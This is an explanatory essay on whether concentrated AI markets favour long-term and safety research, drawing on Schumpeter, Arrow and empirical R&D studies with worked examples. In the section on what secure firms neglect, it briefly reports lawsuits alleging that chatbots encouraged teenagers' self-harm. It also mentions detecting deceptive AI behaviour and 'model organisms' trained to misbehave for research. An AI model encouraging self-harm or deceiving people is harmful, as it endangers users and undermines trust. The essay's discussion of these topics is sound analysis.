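# Does market concentration favor long-horizon and safety research?

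## The claim about secure profits and the terms needed to judge it

Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market's sales. Economists disagree about whether it helps or harms research. Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that large firms with some shelter from rivals drive technical progress. Kenneth Arrow replied in 1962 that a firm already earning a monopolist's profits gains less from a new invention than a firm without such profits. The dispute now extends to artificial intelligence (AI). A handful of companies, called frontier developers, train AI models that are among the most capable. They also do a good deal of the safety research on those models, which is work to make AI systems less likely to cause harm.

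Governments that want both competition and safety may have to choose. In *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, a brief for a policy research centre at Georgetown University, Corrigan (2025) urges the United States to keep large technology companies from closing the AI market to newcomers. In a 2024 working paper, the economists Korinek and Vipra also favour competition in the short term. But they warn that pro-competition measures "may squarely collide with efforts to regulate AI safety", and that safety will have to take priority over competition if AI comes to pose serious dangers.

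The investor Peter Thiel made the general case for secure profits in a 2014 newspaper essay, which Truth on the Market's *Peter Thiel on the Virtues of Monopoly* (2014) quotes at length. Thiel argues that a firm under perfect competition focuses so much on today's margins that it cannot plan for a distant future. A monopolist such as Google, he says, can attend to its workers and its effect on the world, and can pay for research that firms locked in competition "can't dream of". He limits the praise to companies that won their position by creating something new, and concedes that in a world without change a monopolist only collects money from its customers. Thiel was writing about business in general, but his argument is easy to extend to AI, since much safety work is slow and expensive and brings in little revenue.

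### A market with four firms

Suppose four AI developers share a market. Firm A has 40 percent of sales, B has 30, C has 20 and D has 10. One measure of concentration is the combined share of the largest firms, here 70 percent for the top two. Another is the sum of the squared shares, which economists call the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, here 40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 3,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the index rises when a big firm buys a smaller one, even if the number of customers stays the same.

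| Market | Shares (percent) | Two largest firms | Sum of squared shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four equal firms | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 50 | 2,500 |
| The example | 40, 30, 20, 10 | 70 | 3,000 |
| B buys D | 40, 40, 20 | 80 | 3,600 |
| B buys C | 50, 40, 10 | 90 | 4,200 |
| One firm | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |

Neither number measures profit. Rent is profit above what a firm needs to stay in the business, and O'Reilly's *To understand the risks posed by AI, follow the money* traces it to control over a scarce resource. If A sells $4 billion of services at a cost of $3 billion, including the return its investors could get elsewhere, it earns a rent of $1 billion. If D's costs equal its sales, it earns none. If a price war then cuts every price by a quarter, A's rent falls to zero, but the shares and the index do not change.

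How secure a firm's profits are depends on contestability, which is how easily a rival with a better product can take its sales and profits. Suppose A and D swap market shares every two years, each time one of them releases a better model. The index stays at 3,000, yet neither firm can count on its profits for long. A claim about secure profits is therefore about both rent and contestability. Concentration is a rough stand-in for the two, popular partly because sales are easier to observe than costs.

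### Four links from profit to safety

The claim joins four separate propositions, and any one of them could fail while the others hold.

Rents supply money for research, which a firm must pay for whether or not it succeeds. The firm therefore needs funds and a willingness to lose them, and Corrigan notes that competition squeezes the margins from which the funds come. Firm A can pay for an eight-year project at $200 million a year and still keep $800 million of annual rent. Firm D has to persuade investors, which is feasible when the project promises a product and much harder when it promises only to prevent harm to others. The standard example is Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, whose work led to semiconductors, lasers and solar cells. Corrigan judges that without the long-distance telephone monopoly AT&T might have pushed the laboratory towards quicker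 payoffs. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019), a review of Thiel's book, adds Xerox's research centre PARC, the source of Ethernet and laser printing. Both laboratories are famous because they succeeded, and such lists leave out monopolies that spent their rents on nothing memorable. The examples therefore show that rents can pay for long-term research, but they are little evidence of how often this happens.

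Secure profits let a firm be patient. A firm with plenty of cash may still rush if it expects to lose its customers next year. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes AI firms for which stalling probably means closure, or a forced sale to owners who want faster growth. It argues that the wish to survive pushes these firms' care about rare disasters further below the efficient level, the point at which one more dollar of care would prevent just one dollar of expected harm to anybody. This is because a company that will probably be bankrupt in a year loses little more if a one-in-a-hundred catastrophe bankrupts it sooner.

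A larger firm bears more of the harm it causes. Suppose an accident at any of the four developers would cost $10 billion. Of that, $1 billion is profit the whole industry loses because customers are frightened away, divided among the firms in proportion to sales, and $9 billion falls on people outside the industry. If a new model carries a 1 percent chance of such an accident, the expected harm is $100 million. Firm D would bear $1 million of it, firm A $4 million, and a single firm holding the entire market $10 million. A safety test that costs $8 million and removes the danger would therefore be profitable only for the monopolist.

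The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, observes that a developer who delays a release for extra testing risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor. A developer without close competitors runs a smaller risk, so it has less reason to hurry. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, using a formal model in which splitting the same resources among more firms shifts them from safety to speed.

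The first link concerns how much money each firm has, and this last one concerns how many firms there are. Two very rich companies may put heavy pressure on each other to hurry, while a poor company may work slowly if it has no close competitor.

### What secure firms neglect

According to Corrigan, AT&T's Bell Labs also invented the answering machine, the speakerphone and the fibre-optic cable, but the company kept them off the market because it feared they would damage its telephone business. In 1956 an antitrust settlement forced AT&T to license more than 7,800 patents free of charge. Corrigan cites economists who found that follow-on innovation outside telecommunications then rose by 15 percent. The monopoly that paid for the inventions also gave AT&T a reason to withhold some of them. An incumbent is a firm already earning profits in a market that a newcomer might enter. It has less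 reason to innovate when the new profit would partly replace the old, which economists call the replacement effect.

Safety research can threaten an incumbent more directly, by showing that its own product does harm. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that commercial incentives may stop AI companies from studying such harms thoroughly, or from publicising findings that could hurt sales or invite regulation. It points to lawsuits alleging that Character.ai's chatbots encouraged self-harm among teenagers who had formed romantic attachments to them. Small companies have the same motive to avoid such research, but an unwelcome finding costs a company more when its product earns more, so in this respect rent may discourage research that it could easily fund.

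The Slate Star Codex review accepts Thiel's point about long-term thinking but replies that monopoly also removes the pressure to do a good job, and makes an industry less diverse and so more likely to get stuck. It adds, in Thiel's defense, that competition never disappears entirely. Even Google has to worry about other places where advertisers might spend, so the most monopoly-like companies may be near a healthy middle between monopoly and competition. But if Google works hard because it feels threatened, its profits are less secure than the original claim supposed, and competition deserves some of the credit for its research.

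The most serious objection for AI safety is that no firm, however large, counts harm to outsiders. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who did not choose it and that the chooser does not count. In the accident example, $9 billion of the $10 billion is an externality, even if a single firm owns the whole market. A monopolist would count $10 million of harm where firm D counts $1 million, but would still leave out $90 million.

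Bengio and colleagues list market failure among four sources of difficulty in managing AI risk, alongside gaps in scientific understanding, information that developers keep to themselves, and slow or poorly coordinated institutions. They argue that companies have weak incentives to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, especially when those harms fall on third parties. For example, when someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent, the victim suffers the psychological and social harm. Competition makes the trade-off between speed and safety sharper, and governments that see AI as a strategic asset face a similar trade-off as they compete with each other. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, though there is little evidence yet on how well these work over the long term.

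The remaining part is unclear legal liability. Victims can sue under existing law, but a harm may be hard to tie to a particular design choice, and responsibility is spread across the model's developer, the company that built an application on it, the business that deployed the application and the user. Greater use of AI agents, which act with less human oversight, adds to the uncertainty.

Concentration could plausibly ease competitive pressure, but it does much less to address harm to third parties and has no obvious effect on liability. It may even add a danger, since Bengio and colleagues also warn that when a few models underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education, one fault can spread through all of them.

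### Three kinds of safety research

The weight each link and objection deserves depends on the purpose of the research. Some safety research makes products reliable, which customers pay for. Some aims to prevent disasters that would harm everyone, and some produces published knowledge that rivals can use for free. A single project can do all three, but the incentives for each differ.

**Reliability.** *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The supplier first chooses how much safety training to do and bargains with each business over a fee. The businesses then add their own training and compete for customers. Each business's cost per sale is a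 + b/n^β, where n is the amount of safety data, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the size of the penalty for errors, and β is how fast errors fall as n grows.

Competition has two opposite effects on how much each business invests. A business that improves its chatbot wins sales from its rivals, which benefits it but not the industry as a whole, so each business invests more than would maximise the industry's joint profit. For four equal businesses with moderately similar services (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), the formulas imply that a cost saving is worth twice as much to each business as to the industry and, with β equal to 1, that each wants about 41 percent more safety data than would maximise joint profit. But more competitors mean less profit for each. Going from two to eight businesses, with the number of customers unchanged, lowers the amount of safety data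 each one wants by about 28 percent.

In Tsoy's model, a monopolist supplier may invest too little in safety training because it bargains with each business separately and collects only part of the value the training creates. The absence of competitors therefore does not prevent underinvestment in this model. The model is theoretical, with assumed cost curves, and it covers everyday errors but not catastrophic risk.

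A shared hazard is a risk of catastrophe that one developer's work creates and everyone bears, including other developers. Customers can tell when a chatbot gives bad advice, but they cannot tell whether its developer has cut the chance of a catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, and most of the benefit would go to other people anyway. In preventing disasters, developers therefore have almost none of the sales motive that drives Tsoy's travel agencies. The case for secure profits has to rest on spare money, patience, the share of the harm that a large firm bears itself, and less pressure to rush.

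Some evidence suggests that experts see safety research as neglected. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites a survey in which 70 percent of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have more or much more priority. When the question's examples included everyday problems such as biased decisions, that percentage did not change, but fewer people chose "much more". The survey measured opinions about priorities, not spending.

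Appropriability is the share of an innovation's value that the innovator can keep. Suppose firm A could spend $50 million on a method for detecting deceptive behaviour in AI models, worth $100 million to the four developers in proportion to their sales. If A publishes the method for free, it keeps only the $40 million of value to its own business. Its appropriability is 40 percent, and it loses $10 million on the project. For firm D, which has 10 percent of sales, appropriability is 10 percent. A firm with the whole market would keep the full $100 million and fund the project. But it would have no rivals to share the method with and perhaps little reason to publish it, and academics and regulators would be worse off without it.

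A developer loses less when rivals freely use its safety research than when they freely use its ordinary inventions. If an accident at developer B would also frighten developer A's customers, A gains when B copies A's safety method. Even competing developers therefore have some reason to publish safety results, though they would keep secret any results that improved their products.

The safety research that AI companies publish is uneven. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney and Guest (2024) sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI released between January 2022 and July 2024 into nine approaches, and weighed the companies' incentives to pursue each. They identified three neglected areas: building AI systems that are safe by design, for instance with formal proofs of how they will behave; studying the risks of AI systems interacting with one another;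 and "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study the fault. The count leaves out any work the companies kept private, so it is a better measure of shared knowledge than of total effort.

### Long-term research and safety research

Long-term research is work whose payoff, if any, lies years away. Some safety research fits that description, such as the search for designs with provable behaviour, but much of it does not. Testing a finished model for dangerous abilities in the weeks before release is short-term safety research, and so is the extra training that stops a travel chatbot from inventing refund rules. Some long-term research also has nothing to do with preventing harm, like the work at Bell Labs that produced the transistor.

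Long-horizon research and safety research overlap, so evidence about one can look like evidence about the other. Both cost money now for an uncertain return, so rents and patience might help both. But a developer with money and time can instead build more capable models, and a long-term programme to do that could raise the shared hazard. In the race model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more resources per firm always bring the most advanced systems sooner, whatever their effect on safety. A finding that large firms spend more on research, or wait longer for results, therefore supports the links about money and patience but doesn't show how firms would use either.

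## 1942 to 1962: Schumpeter's case for the large firm and Arrow's reply

Economists usually trace the idea that secure profits give firms money and time for research to Joseph Schumpeter's *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942). Schumpeter, an Austrian economist at Harvard, was asking whether capitalism could survive, and he first had to explain its past success. Output had kept growing since the 1890s, when very large companies became common, although the economic theory of his day gave reasons to expect such companies to restrict output.

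That theory took perfect competition as its standard. Under perfect competition, many small firms sell the same product at a price none of them can influence, and new firms enter until nobody earns a rent. A firm that can set its own price does better by selling less and charging more, so large companies look harmful. Schumpeter accepted this reasoning for an industry whose products and methods stay the same, but he thought it settled little about capitalism, where they are always changing.

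### Protection and threat in Schumpeter's book

In what Schumpeter called creative destruction, new products, methods and forms of business keep displacing old ones. Small neighbourhood shops may avoid price competition for years, and another shop of the same kind may change little, but department stores, mail-order houses and supermarkets ruin them. Schumpeter thought this kind of competition mattered far more than price competition because it threatens a firm's existence and not only its margin.

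It also makes long-term investment risky. Schumpeter compared such investment to "shooting at a target that is not only indistinct but moving". A company will build an expensive plant only if it has some protection against rivals who make the plant obsolete or copy its product. Patents, secrecy and long contracts can help. Where they fail, a company may charge high prices to recover its costs sooner, or hold spare capacity to discourage rivals. An official who looks at the industry on a single day sees only restriction, but Schumpeter argued that such practices can help an industry grow over time, just as brakes allow cars to travel faster.

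In Schumpeter's account, profit also carries a firm through bad years, and the few very large profits tempt investors into ventures that mostly disappoint. He estimated that even in the prosperous 1920s about half of American corporations made a loss, no profit, or too little to have justified the investment. He argued that large firms also have better access to finance and can put more of an industry under its ablest managers. As soon as they can afford it, they set up research departments whose staff's livelihoods depend on finding improvements. If competition were perfect and rivals could copy instantly, hardly anyone would introduce a new product.

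Schumpeter thought firms with this protection were still at risk. The threat of a new product "disciplines before it attacks", he wrote, so a businessman with no visible rival still feels that he has competitors. He thought a firm could remain the only seller for decades, but in general only if it kept improving and did not exploit its position as a textbook monopolist would.

Schumpeter's best illustration is the Aluminum Company of America, which most economists of the time called a monopoly. Between 1890 and 1929, the price of its basic product fell to about 12 percent of its starting level, or 8.8 percent after adjusting for general prices. Output rose from 30 to 103,400 metric tons, and patent protection had ended in 1909. The figures show that a single seller can keep improving for a long time, but not that several sellers would have done worse. Schumpeter complained that the company's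 critics assumed rivals would have matched it, but his praise depends on assuming that they would not have.

### The slogan

Later writers simplified the argument. Baker (2007), in *Beyond Schumpeter vs. Arrow*, describes a familiar controversy between the "Schumpeterian view that monopolies favor innovation" and the view, often associated with Arrow, that competition does. Katz and Shelanski, in *"Schumpeterian" Competition and Antitrust Policy in High-Tech Markets*, discuss a Schumpeterian School that wants antitrust enforcers to rely less on short-term signs of competition. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, argues in *How Schumpeterian Profits Create a Virtuous Cycle of Innovation* (2026) that market power lowers the cost of raising money for research.

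Schumpeter's argument in the book is more guarded than the slogan. He wrote that size is neither necessary nor sufficient for the superiority he described. He did not defend ordinary cartels that fix prices without improving anyone's methods, and he thought economy-wide cartels could conceivably "sabotage all progress". He opposed indiscriminate trust-busting but said his argument was not a case against state regulation. He also thought that lasting monopoly hardly exists without government support. Shapiro (2012), in *Competition and Innovation*, calls him "no fan of entrenched monopolies".

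Schumpeter also measures success by total output over decades. He gives no figures for research intensity (research spending as a share of sales) and says little about how far ahead a company's researchers look. His closest remark to Thiel's claim about patience is that a single seller benefits mainly from protection against temporary disorder in its market and room for long-range planning. He does not discuss whether a firm would use that room to prevent harm to outsiders.

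Schumpeter's argument about finance has weakened the most. Shapiro thinks it matters much less now that firms can raise money from highly developed capital markets, including venture capital. That reply works for research that promises a product, but when safety research only prevents accidents to people outside the company, the company's own above-normal profits may still be the main commercial source of money.

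Schumpeter also expected large organisations to make innovation routine, with teams of specialists producing improvements on demand. Many historians of technology concluded that he had shifted from admiring the lone entrepreneur to admiring the corporate laboratory. Langlois (2026) disagrees and finds the same prediction in a book that Schumpeter had revised by 1926, before he moved to Harvard. Schumpeter concluded that if innovation became routine, a socialist administration could manage it as well as a private company could. Langlois thinks Schumpeter was wrong to expect innovation to become routine, because new products depend on knowledge of particular times and places that nobody can calculate in advance. Langlois credits corporate laboratories with many important ideas but only a few innovations.

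### Why Arrow expected too little research

Schumpeter compared large firms with small ones over time. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), Arrow asked instead whether any kind of market would spend enough on research. He treated invention as the production of information and gave three reasons why private firms would produce too little of it.

Uncertainty is one reason Arrow gave for expecting markets to underinvest in research. Nobody can predict what a project will find, and firms cannot insure themselves against failure because insurance would weaken their incentive to succeed, just as fire insurance can make an owner careless. Arrow saw a partial remedy in large corporations, which can run many projects, each small relative to revenue, and use the successes to cover the losses. This advantage comes from size and variety, so a corporation with ten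 products has it even when it faces strong rivals in every market, while a monopolist with one product and one project does not.

Information is also indivisible. A firm pays the same to discover a new process whether it will make ten units with it or ten million, and once the discovery exists, letting another user have it costs almost nothing. It would therefore be best used at a price near zero, but that would leave the inventor without income. Any price high enough to reward the inventor keeps some people from using it.

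The third difficulty is appropriability, or how much of the value of information its producer can capture. Buyers cannot judge a piece of information before seeing it, and once they have seen it, they no longer need to pay for it. Patents solve only part of this problem. Arrow imagined tests that reveal a metal's resistance to heat. The discoverer might charge manufacturers who use the metal in furnaces, but could hardly charge another inventor who hears of the result and starts testing related metals. Workers who change jobs also take knowledge with them.

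All three problems are worse for basic research, whose results are useful only as input to further research. The value of those results is harder to predict, and a firm profits from them mainly by keeping others from using them, which slows everyone's later work. Arrow's prediction of underinvestment is therefore strongest for research far from any product, which includes much long-term research and some safety research.

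Some private research receives too much money. Hirshleifer (1971) noted that information can be profitable to its owner even when it has no social use. A trader who learns of a bad harvest a day early can make money from the news, even though it does not make the harvest any larger. Firms may similarly spend heavily to make a discovery slightly before their rivals. Arrow's argument therefore does not show that every kind of research is underfunded.

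### A cost-cutting invention, step by step

Arrow then compared the reward for an invention under monopoly and under competition. He ignored the difficulty of profiting from an invention that others can copy, so that he could isolate the effect of market structure. In his competitive industry, an inventor can charge producers any royalty for the new method, and nobody copies it without paying. In his monopoly, no other firm can enter and only the monopolist can invent.

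Suppose buyers buy Q units when the price is 100 − Q, and each unit costs 60 to make. An invention cuts that cost to 50.

The monopolist earns (100 − Q) × Q in revenue, so selling one more unit adds about 100 − 2Q. It increases output until this added revenue equals the cost of a unit.

| | Cost per unit | Units sold | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the invention | 60 | 20 | 80 | 20 × 20 = 400 |
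| After the invention | 50 | 25 | 75 | 25 × 25 = 625 |

The monopolist gains 625 − 400 = 225. It saves 10 on each of the 20 units it already sold, for a total of 200, and gains the other 25 by selling five more units.

In the competitive industry, the price starts at 60, buyers take 40 units and producers earn no rent. The inventor would like the producers to charge 75, the price a monopolist with costs of 50 would choose. But any producer can go back to the old method and sell at 60, so the price cannot rise above that. Since the new method costs 50 a unit, the highest royalty is 10. The price remains 60, and the inventor collects 10 × 40 = 400.

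Society would gain most if every producer could use the method free of charge. The price would fall to 50 and buyers would take 50 units. The first 40 units would each cost 10 less to make, a gain of 400. Buyers value the ten extra units at between 60 and 50, or 55 on average, which is 5 more than each costs to make, so these units add another 50. The total gain is 450.

A research project costing 300 would therefore attract the independent inventor but not the monopolist, and one costing 425 would benefit society but attract neither. Shapiro notes that the economist Jean Tirole named the monopolist's disadvantage the replacement effect. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of the debate, defines the incentive to innovate as the difference between a firm's profit with the research and its profit without it. All of the inventor's new income counts as gain because the inventor makes nothing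 without the research, while the monopolist already makes 400.

The gap depends on how large the invention is. With the same demand and a starting cost of 60, Arrow's formulas give these gains:

| New cost per unit | Protected monopolist | Inventor in a competitive market | Society | Inventor's gain ÷ monopolist's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 20.25 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.98 |
| 50 | 225 | 400 | 450 | 1.78 |
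| 30 | 825 | 1,200 | 1,650 | 1.45 |
| 10 | 1,625 | 2,025 | 3,250 | 1.25 |

The monopolist's gain is smallest relative to the inventor's for small improvements, where it is about half as large because the monopolist sells half as many units. For a radical invention the two gains are proportionally closer, but the difference between them rises to 400, which is all of the monopolist's old profit. The inventor also captures a smaller share of the social gain from a radical invention, 62 percent in the last row compared with 89 percent when the new cost is 50. Arrow tentatively concluded that even competitive markets are biased against major inventions.

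Schumpeter had already considered a similar charge, that large firms suppress better methods to protect the value of their old machines. He replied that any sensible manager, including a socialist one, ignores money already spent and adopts whatever brings the best return from now on. The example partly supports him, since a monopolist given the invention for free would use it and gain 225. Arrow's effect concerns the earlier decision about how much to spend on finding the invention.

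### The assumptions that carry the result

The inventor's advantage depends on perfect patents. If producers could copy half of the saving without permission, they could make the product for 55, so the inventor could charge a royalty of only 5. The price would fall to 55, buyers would take 45 units, and royalties would come to 225, the same as the monopolist's gain. If producers could copy more than half, the monopolist would have the stronger reason to invent, since it has no rivals to copy it. Without royalties, a small producer that makes one unit and cannot expand would gain just 10. Arrow accepted that greater appropriability was the only possible ground for thinking monopoly superior, although that advantage must outweigh the replacement effect.

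The monopolist's weak incentive depends on other firms being unable to enter the market. If an outsider could use the invention to enter, the monopolist would also weigh the 400 of profit it stood to lose. Economists worked out this case from 1982 onward. Arrow stated the no-entry condition himself, and he counted a temporary monopoly, which new firms could enter with their own innovations, as closer to competition than to monopoly.

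By that definition, Schumpeter's large firm counts mostly as competitive in Arrow's comparison, because the next product always threatens it. Arrow's inventor, who collects 400 because nobody may copy the method, has the kind of protection that Schumpeter thought innovation required. Shapiro argues along these lines that the two positions are compatible. A firm has less incentive to innovate when it keeps its profit either way, and more when it can win the profit only by innovating.

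### Safety research in Arrow's framework

The inventions in Arrow's model earn money because they cut costs or create something buyers want. Some safety research does the same, such as the reliability work in Tsoy's model, and the replacement effect applies to that research too.

Research that protects outsiders is different because it can earn the inventor nothing under either market structure. Suppose that the product costs 50 to make and that each unit does 10 of harm to people who neither make nor buy it. A new method removes the harm at no extra cost. A competitive industry would sell 50 units, so the method would prevent harm worth 500, but no producer would pay a royalty for it. A monopolist would cause half as much harm without the method, but only because it would sell 25 units. It could prevent the remaining 250 of harm by using the method, but it would gain nothing by doing so.

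The law can change these rewards more than market structure does. If firms had to compensate their victims, a unit would cost 60 without the method and 50 with it, as in the original example. If a regulator instead banned sales without the method, the monopolist would earn 625 with it and nothing without it. The inventor in the competitive industry could charge a royalty of 25, which would bring the price to 75, and also earn 625.

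| Rule | Protected monopolist's gain | Inventor's gain in a competitive market |
|---|---|---|
| Firms pay nothing for the harm | 0 | 0 |
| Firms compensate the victims | 225 | 400 |
| No sales without the method | 625 | 625 |

The replacement effect disappears under the ban because the monopolist can no longer earn its old profit. But the arithmetic assumes that courts can trace the harm and that a regulator can tell whether a method works. Both assumptions are doubtful for rare AI catastrophes.

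With no rule, the real gain may be slightly above zero, because an accident also hurts the firms that cause it. A dominant firm bears more of that loss than a small one, but this advantage is unrelated to Schumpeter's argument about finance and protection.

Charging for a safety method also does more damage than charging for an ordinary invention. A royalty that discourages a producer from using a cheaper process hurts that producer and its customers, but a royalty that discourages an AI developer from using a method that prevents catastrophe increases the risk for everyone.

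Arrow concluded that the government, or some other body that does not have to make a profit, should finance research. He observed that universities, governments and private individuals already did most basic research, and he suggested contracts with individual researchers who could rent the equipment they needed. In a comment published with the paper, his RAND colleague C. J. Hitch explained that government contracts can also leave one company without competitors. Before the Second World War, aircraft companies built prototypes at their own expense, and the winner of a flying competition received the production contract. By the time Hitch wrote, developing a new aircraft or missile cost between $0.5 billion and $2 billion, so the Air Force usually chose a winner from drawings and paid its costs. Companies made optimistic promises to win, and the winner then had no competitor. A government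 that paid a single AI developer for safety research could have much the same problem.

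## 1959 to 2018: Firm size, concentration and long-term research as measured

In *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959), the economist Richard Nelson asked why companies pay for any basic research at all. He stressed that nobody can tell where such research will lead. Louis Pasteur, for example, was studying chicken cholera when he accidentally gave some birds a weak strain. They fell ill and recovered. To avoid wasting them, he later gave them a fresh culture that should have killed them, but they stayed healthy. He then changed the direction of his research to find out why.

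A company that pays for basic research profits only if the discovery is useful in a business it is already in. This seldom happens to a firm with one product and is more likely for a firm with many. Nylon came out of basic research at the chemical company DuPont, whose chemists noticed that they could draw filaments from a molten polymer. It proved useful in textiles, cars and military equipment, and DuPont did business in all three. In firm data from 2000 to 2006, spending on basic research also appears to rise with the range of a firm's activities, even among firms of similar size.

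Nelson noted that a firm can have a wide range of products without having a monopoly in any of them, and Arrow later made a similar point about pooling risks. But Nelson also gave reasons why competition discourages basic research. A firm with close rivals avoids work that will not lead quickly to a patent, because it must either keep the result secret or lose it to them. He also made Thiel's point about patience long before Thiel, and added that a monopolist can hold an idea until it becomes useful.

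Because secrecy slows science, Nelson favoured public money for universities and for laboratories shared by whole industries, rather than government protection of monopolies. He thought a society that left basic research to business would have to accept large diversified firms with near-monopolies in several markets. In his later *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Research"*, Nelson judged that many of these points had lasted, but that he had been partly wrong about patents. Some owners had patented basic results, which raised appropriability and, in his view, caused new problems for everyone else's research.

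### Size and concentration in the data

Economists began to test Schumpeter's ideas on large samples in the 1960s. Scherer (1965), in *Firm Size, Market Structure, Opportunity, and the Output of Patented Inventions*, compared companies' patents with their size, their range of products, their monopoly power and the technological opportunity in their industries, meaning how readily the state of science allows improvements. *Innovation Rivalry* (Scott and Scott, 2014) credits that paper and its 1967 sequel with finding that the apparent effect of market structure shrank once Scherer allowed for opportunity, which explained more of the differences.

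Suppose drug makers are concentrated and spend 10 percent of sales on research, while furniture makers are fragmented and spend 1 percent. Chemistry and biology give drug makers many promising leads, and furniture makers have few. If drug makers would spend 10 percent under any market structure, comparing the two industries makes concentration seem to favour research when the difference comes from the science.

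By the early 1980s, economists had a tentative consensus that research intensity rose with firm size up to about the size of the smallest Fortune 500 companies, then levelled off or fell. Cohen, Levin and Mowery (1987), in *Firm Size and R&D Intensity*, thought this consensus rested on poor data, because earlier researchers had usually assigned each company to one industry, even if it sold products in many. Those researchers also mixed up several arguments for why size should matter. An advantage in raising money would depend on the company's total size, while an advantage in spreading research costs over more output would depend on the size of the particular business.

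Cohen and colleagues could separate the two because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American competition agency, had collected figures for each line of business inside large companies. Their sample covered 2,494 business units of 345 firms, in 244 manufacturing lines. For each unit, they measured company-financed research and development (R&D) from 1975 to 1977 as a share of sales. They also had a survey in which industry respondents rated, on seven-point scales, how relevant various sciences were to their business and how well patents, secrecy and other means protected an innovation.

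At first, firm size seemed to have a slight effect on a unit's research intensity. A firm would have had to grow by $17 billion to raise a unit's research intensity by one percentage point, and size explained about 1 percent of the variation among units that did research. This effect depended on seven observations out of 1,797. Two of the seven units sold military products, and their figures may have included research that the Pentagon paid for. Several others had doubtful accounting or belonged to badly defined industries. Without the seven units, size explained less than a third of 1 percent of the variation, and its effect disappeared once the analysis compared units within the same industry.

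Differences between industries explained nearly half of the variation in research intensity. Eleven measured industry characteristics, including scientific opportunity, the nature of demand and firms' ability to capture the returns from their research, explained about half of that industry effect. Larger business units were more likely to do some research, but among units that did any, larger ones were no more research-intensive.

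Concentration was no better a predictor of research. In a 1985 paper, the same three economists had found that research intensity and innovation first rose and then fell as an industry became more concentrated, a curve that later papers tried to explain. The effect weakened sharply when they compared industries with similar ratings for opportunity and appropriability. In the 1987 study, concentration was statistically insignificant in nearly every test, so chance could easily have produced the remaining association. Scott and Scott describe John Scott's 1984 analysis of the FTC data, in which the curve disappeared after he controlled for the firm and its broad industry.

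These studies do not compare giants with start-ups, because nearly all the firms were among the 1,000 largest American manufacturers. The 1987 paper measures spending but has no adequate measure of what the spending achieved. Research also causes some concentration, because a successful inventor takes sales from its rivals, and a correlation cannot separate that effect from Schumpeter's. Natural experiments, in which an outside event changes the threat incumbents face, address this problem better.

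The literature kept growing without a clear resolution. Cohen and Levin reviewed it in *Empirical studies of innovation and market structure* (1989), and Cohen returned to the effects of size and concentration in *Fifty Years of Empirical Studies of Innovative Activity and Performance* (2010). Scott and Scott cite the 2010 survey for the findings that many researchers have seen the curve and that it disappears with sufficient controls for opportunity. Evans (2013) complains in *An Introduction to Levin, Klevorick, Nelson, and Winter (1987)* that, despite hundreds of published studies, the economics of innovation "has not advanced much".

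A raw correlation between concentration and research across industries is weak evidence for the claim about secure profits, because it mostly disappears when the industries compared are alike in other respects. The AI industry has unusually rich technical opportunities, so based on these studies, one would expect its high research spending whether four firms or forty shared the market.

### Spreading the cost of research

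Earlier economists saw no advantage to size when research spending rose only in proportion to sales, partly because large firms also produced fewer patents and innovations per research dollar. Cohen and Klepper (1996), in *A Reprise of Size and R&D*, argued that both patterns fit a real advantage of size, which they called cost spreading. A discovery costs the same however many units it is used in, as Arrow had noted, so it is worth more to a firm that sells more.

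Suppose two firms make the same product, and each can run research projects that cost $1 million apiece. The best project cuts the cost of making a unit by $2.00, and the next four cut it by a further $1.00, $0.67, $0.50 and $0.40. Each firm expects its sales to stay the same and uses its discoveries only in its own factories.

| Project | Saving per unit | Value to a firm selling 1.2 million units | Value to a firm selling 2.4 million units |
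|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.00 | $2.4 million | $4.8 million |
| 2 | $1.00 | $1.2 million | $2.4 million |
| 3 | $0.67 | $0.8 million | $1.6 million |
| 4 | $0.50 | $0.6 million | $1.2 million |
| 5 | $0.40 | $0.48 million | $0.96 million |

The smaller firm runs two projects and the larger firm runs four, so their research intensity is the same if they charge the same price. Each research dollar returns $2.50 to the larger firm and $1.80 to the smaller one, although the larger firm seems less productive when measured by savings per unit. Its $4 million saves a total of $4.17 a unit, while the smaller firm's $2 million saves $3.00. The larger firm's third and fourth projects are harder, which lowers its average saving per research dollar, but it runs them because it can use the results on more units.

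Evidence on returns fits this account. Lichtenberg and Siegel (1989), in *The Impact of R&D Investment on Productivity*, used confidential American census records for 1972 to 1985 and found that the return on company-financed research rose with firm size. The newsletter writer Matt Clancy, in *Big firms have different incentives*, argues that cost spreading steers large firms towards improving their manufacturing processes. Outsiders rarely see these improvements, so counts of visible innovations may understate large firms' output. In some industries, large firms look more productive even on a simple count. *R&D Costs, Innovative Output and Firm Size in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (1995), based on project records from a small sample of 12 American drug companies, reports a lower development cost per approved drug at larger firms.

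Cost spreading depends on the number of units a firm sells, and a firm can sell many units without market power. Suppose the larger firm has a tenth of a world market of 24 million units and the smaller firm is the only seller in its own country. The larger firm still runs four projects and the smaller firm still runs two. Market power can also reduce research. If the larger firm gained market power and raised its price, and its sales fell from 2.4 million to 1.4 million units, the third project would be worth only $0.93 million and the firm would stop after two.

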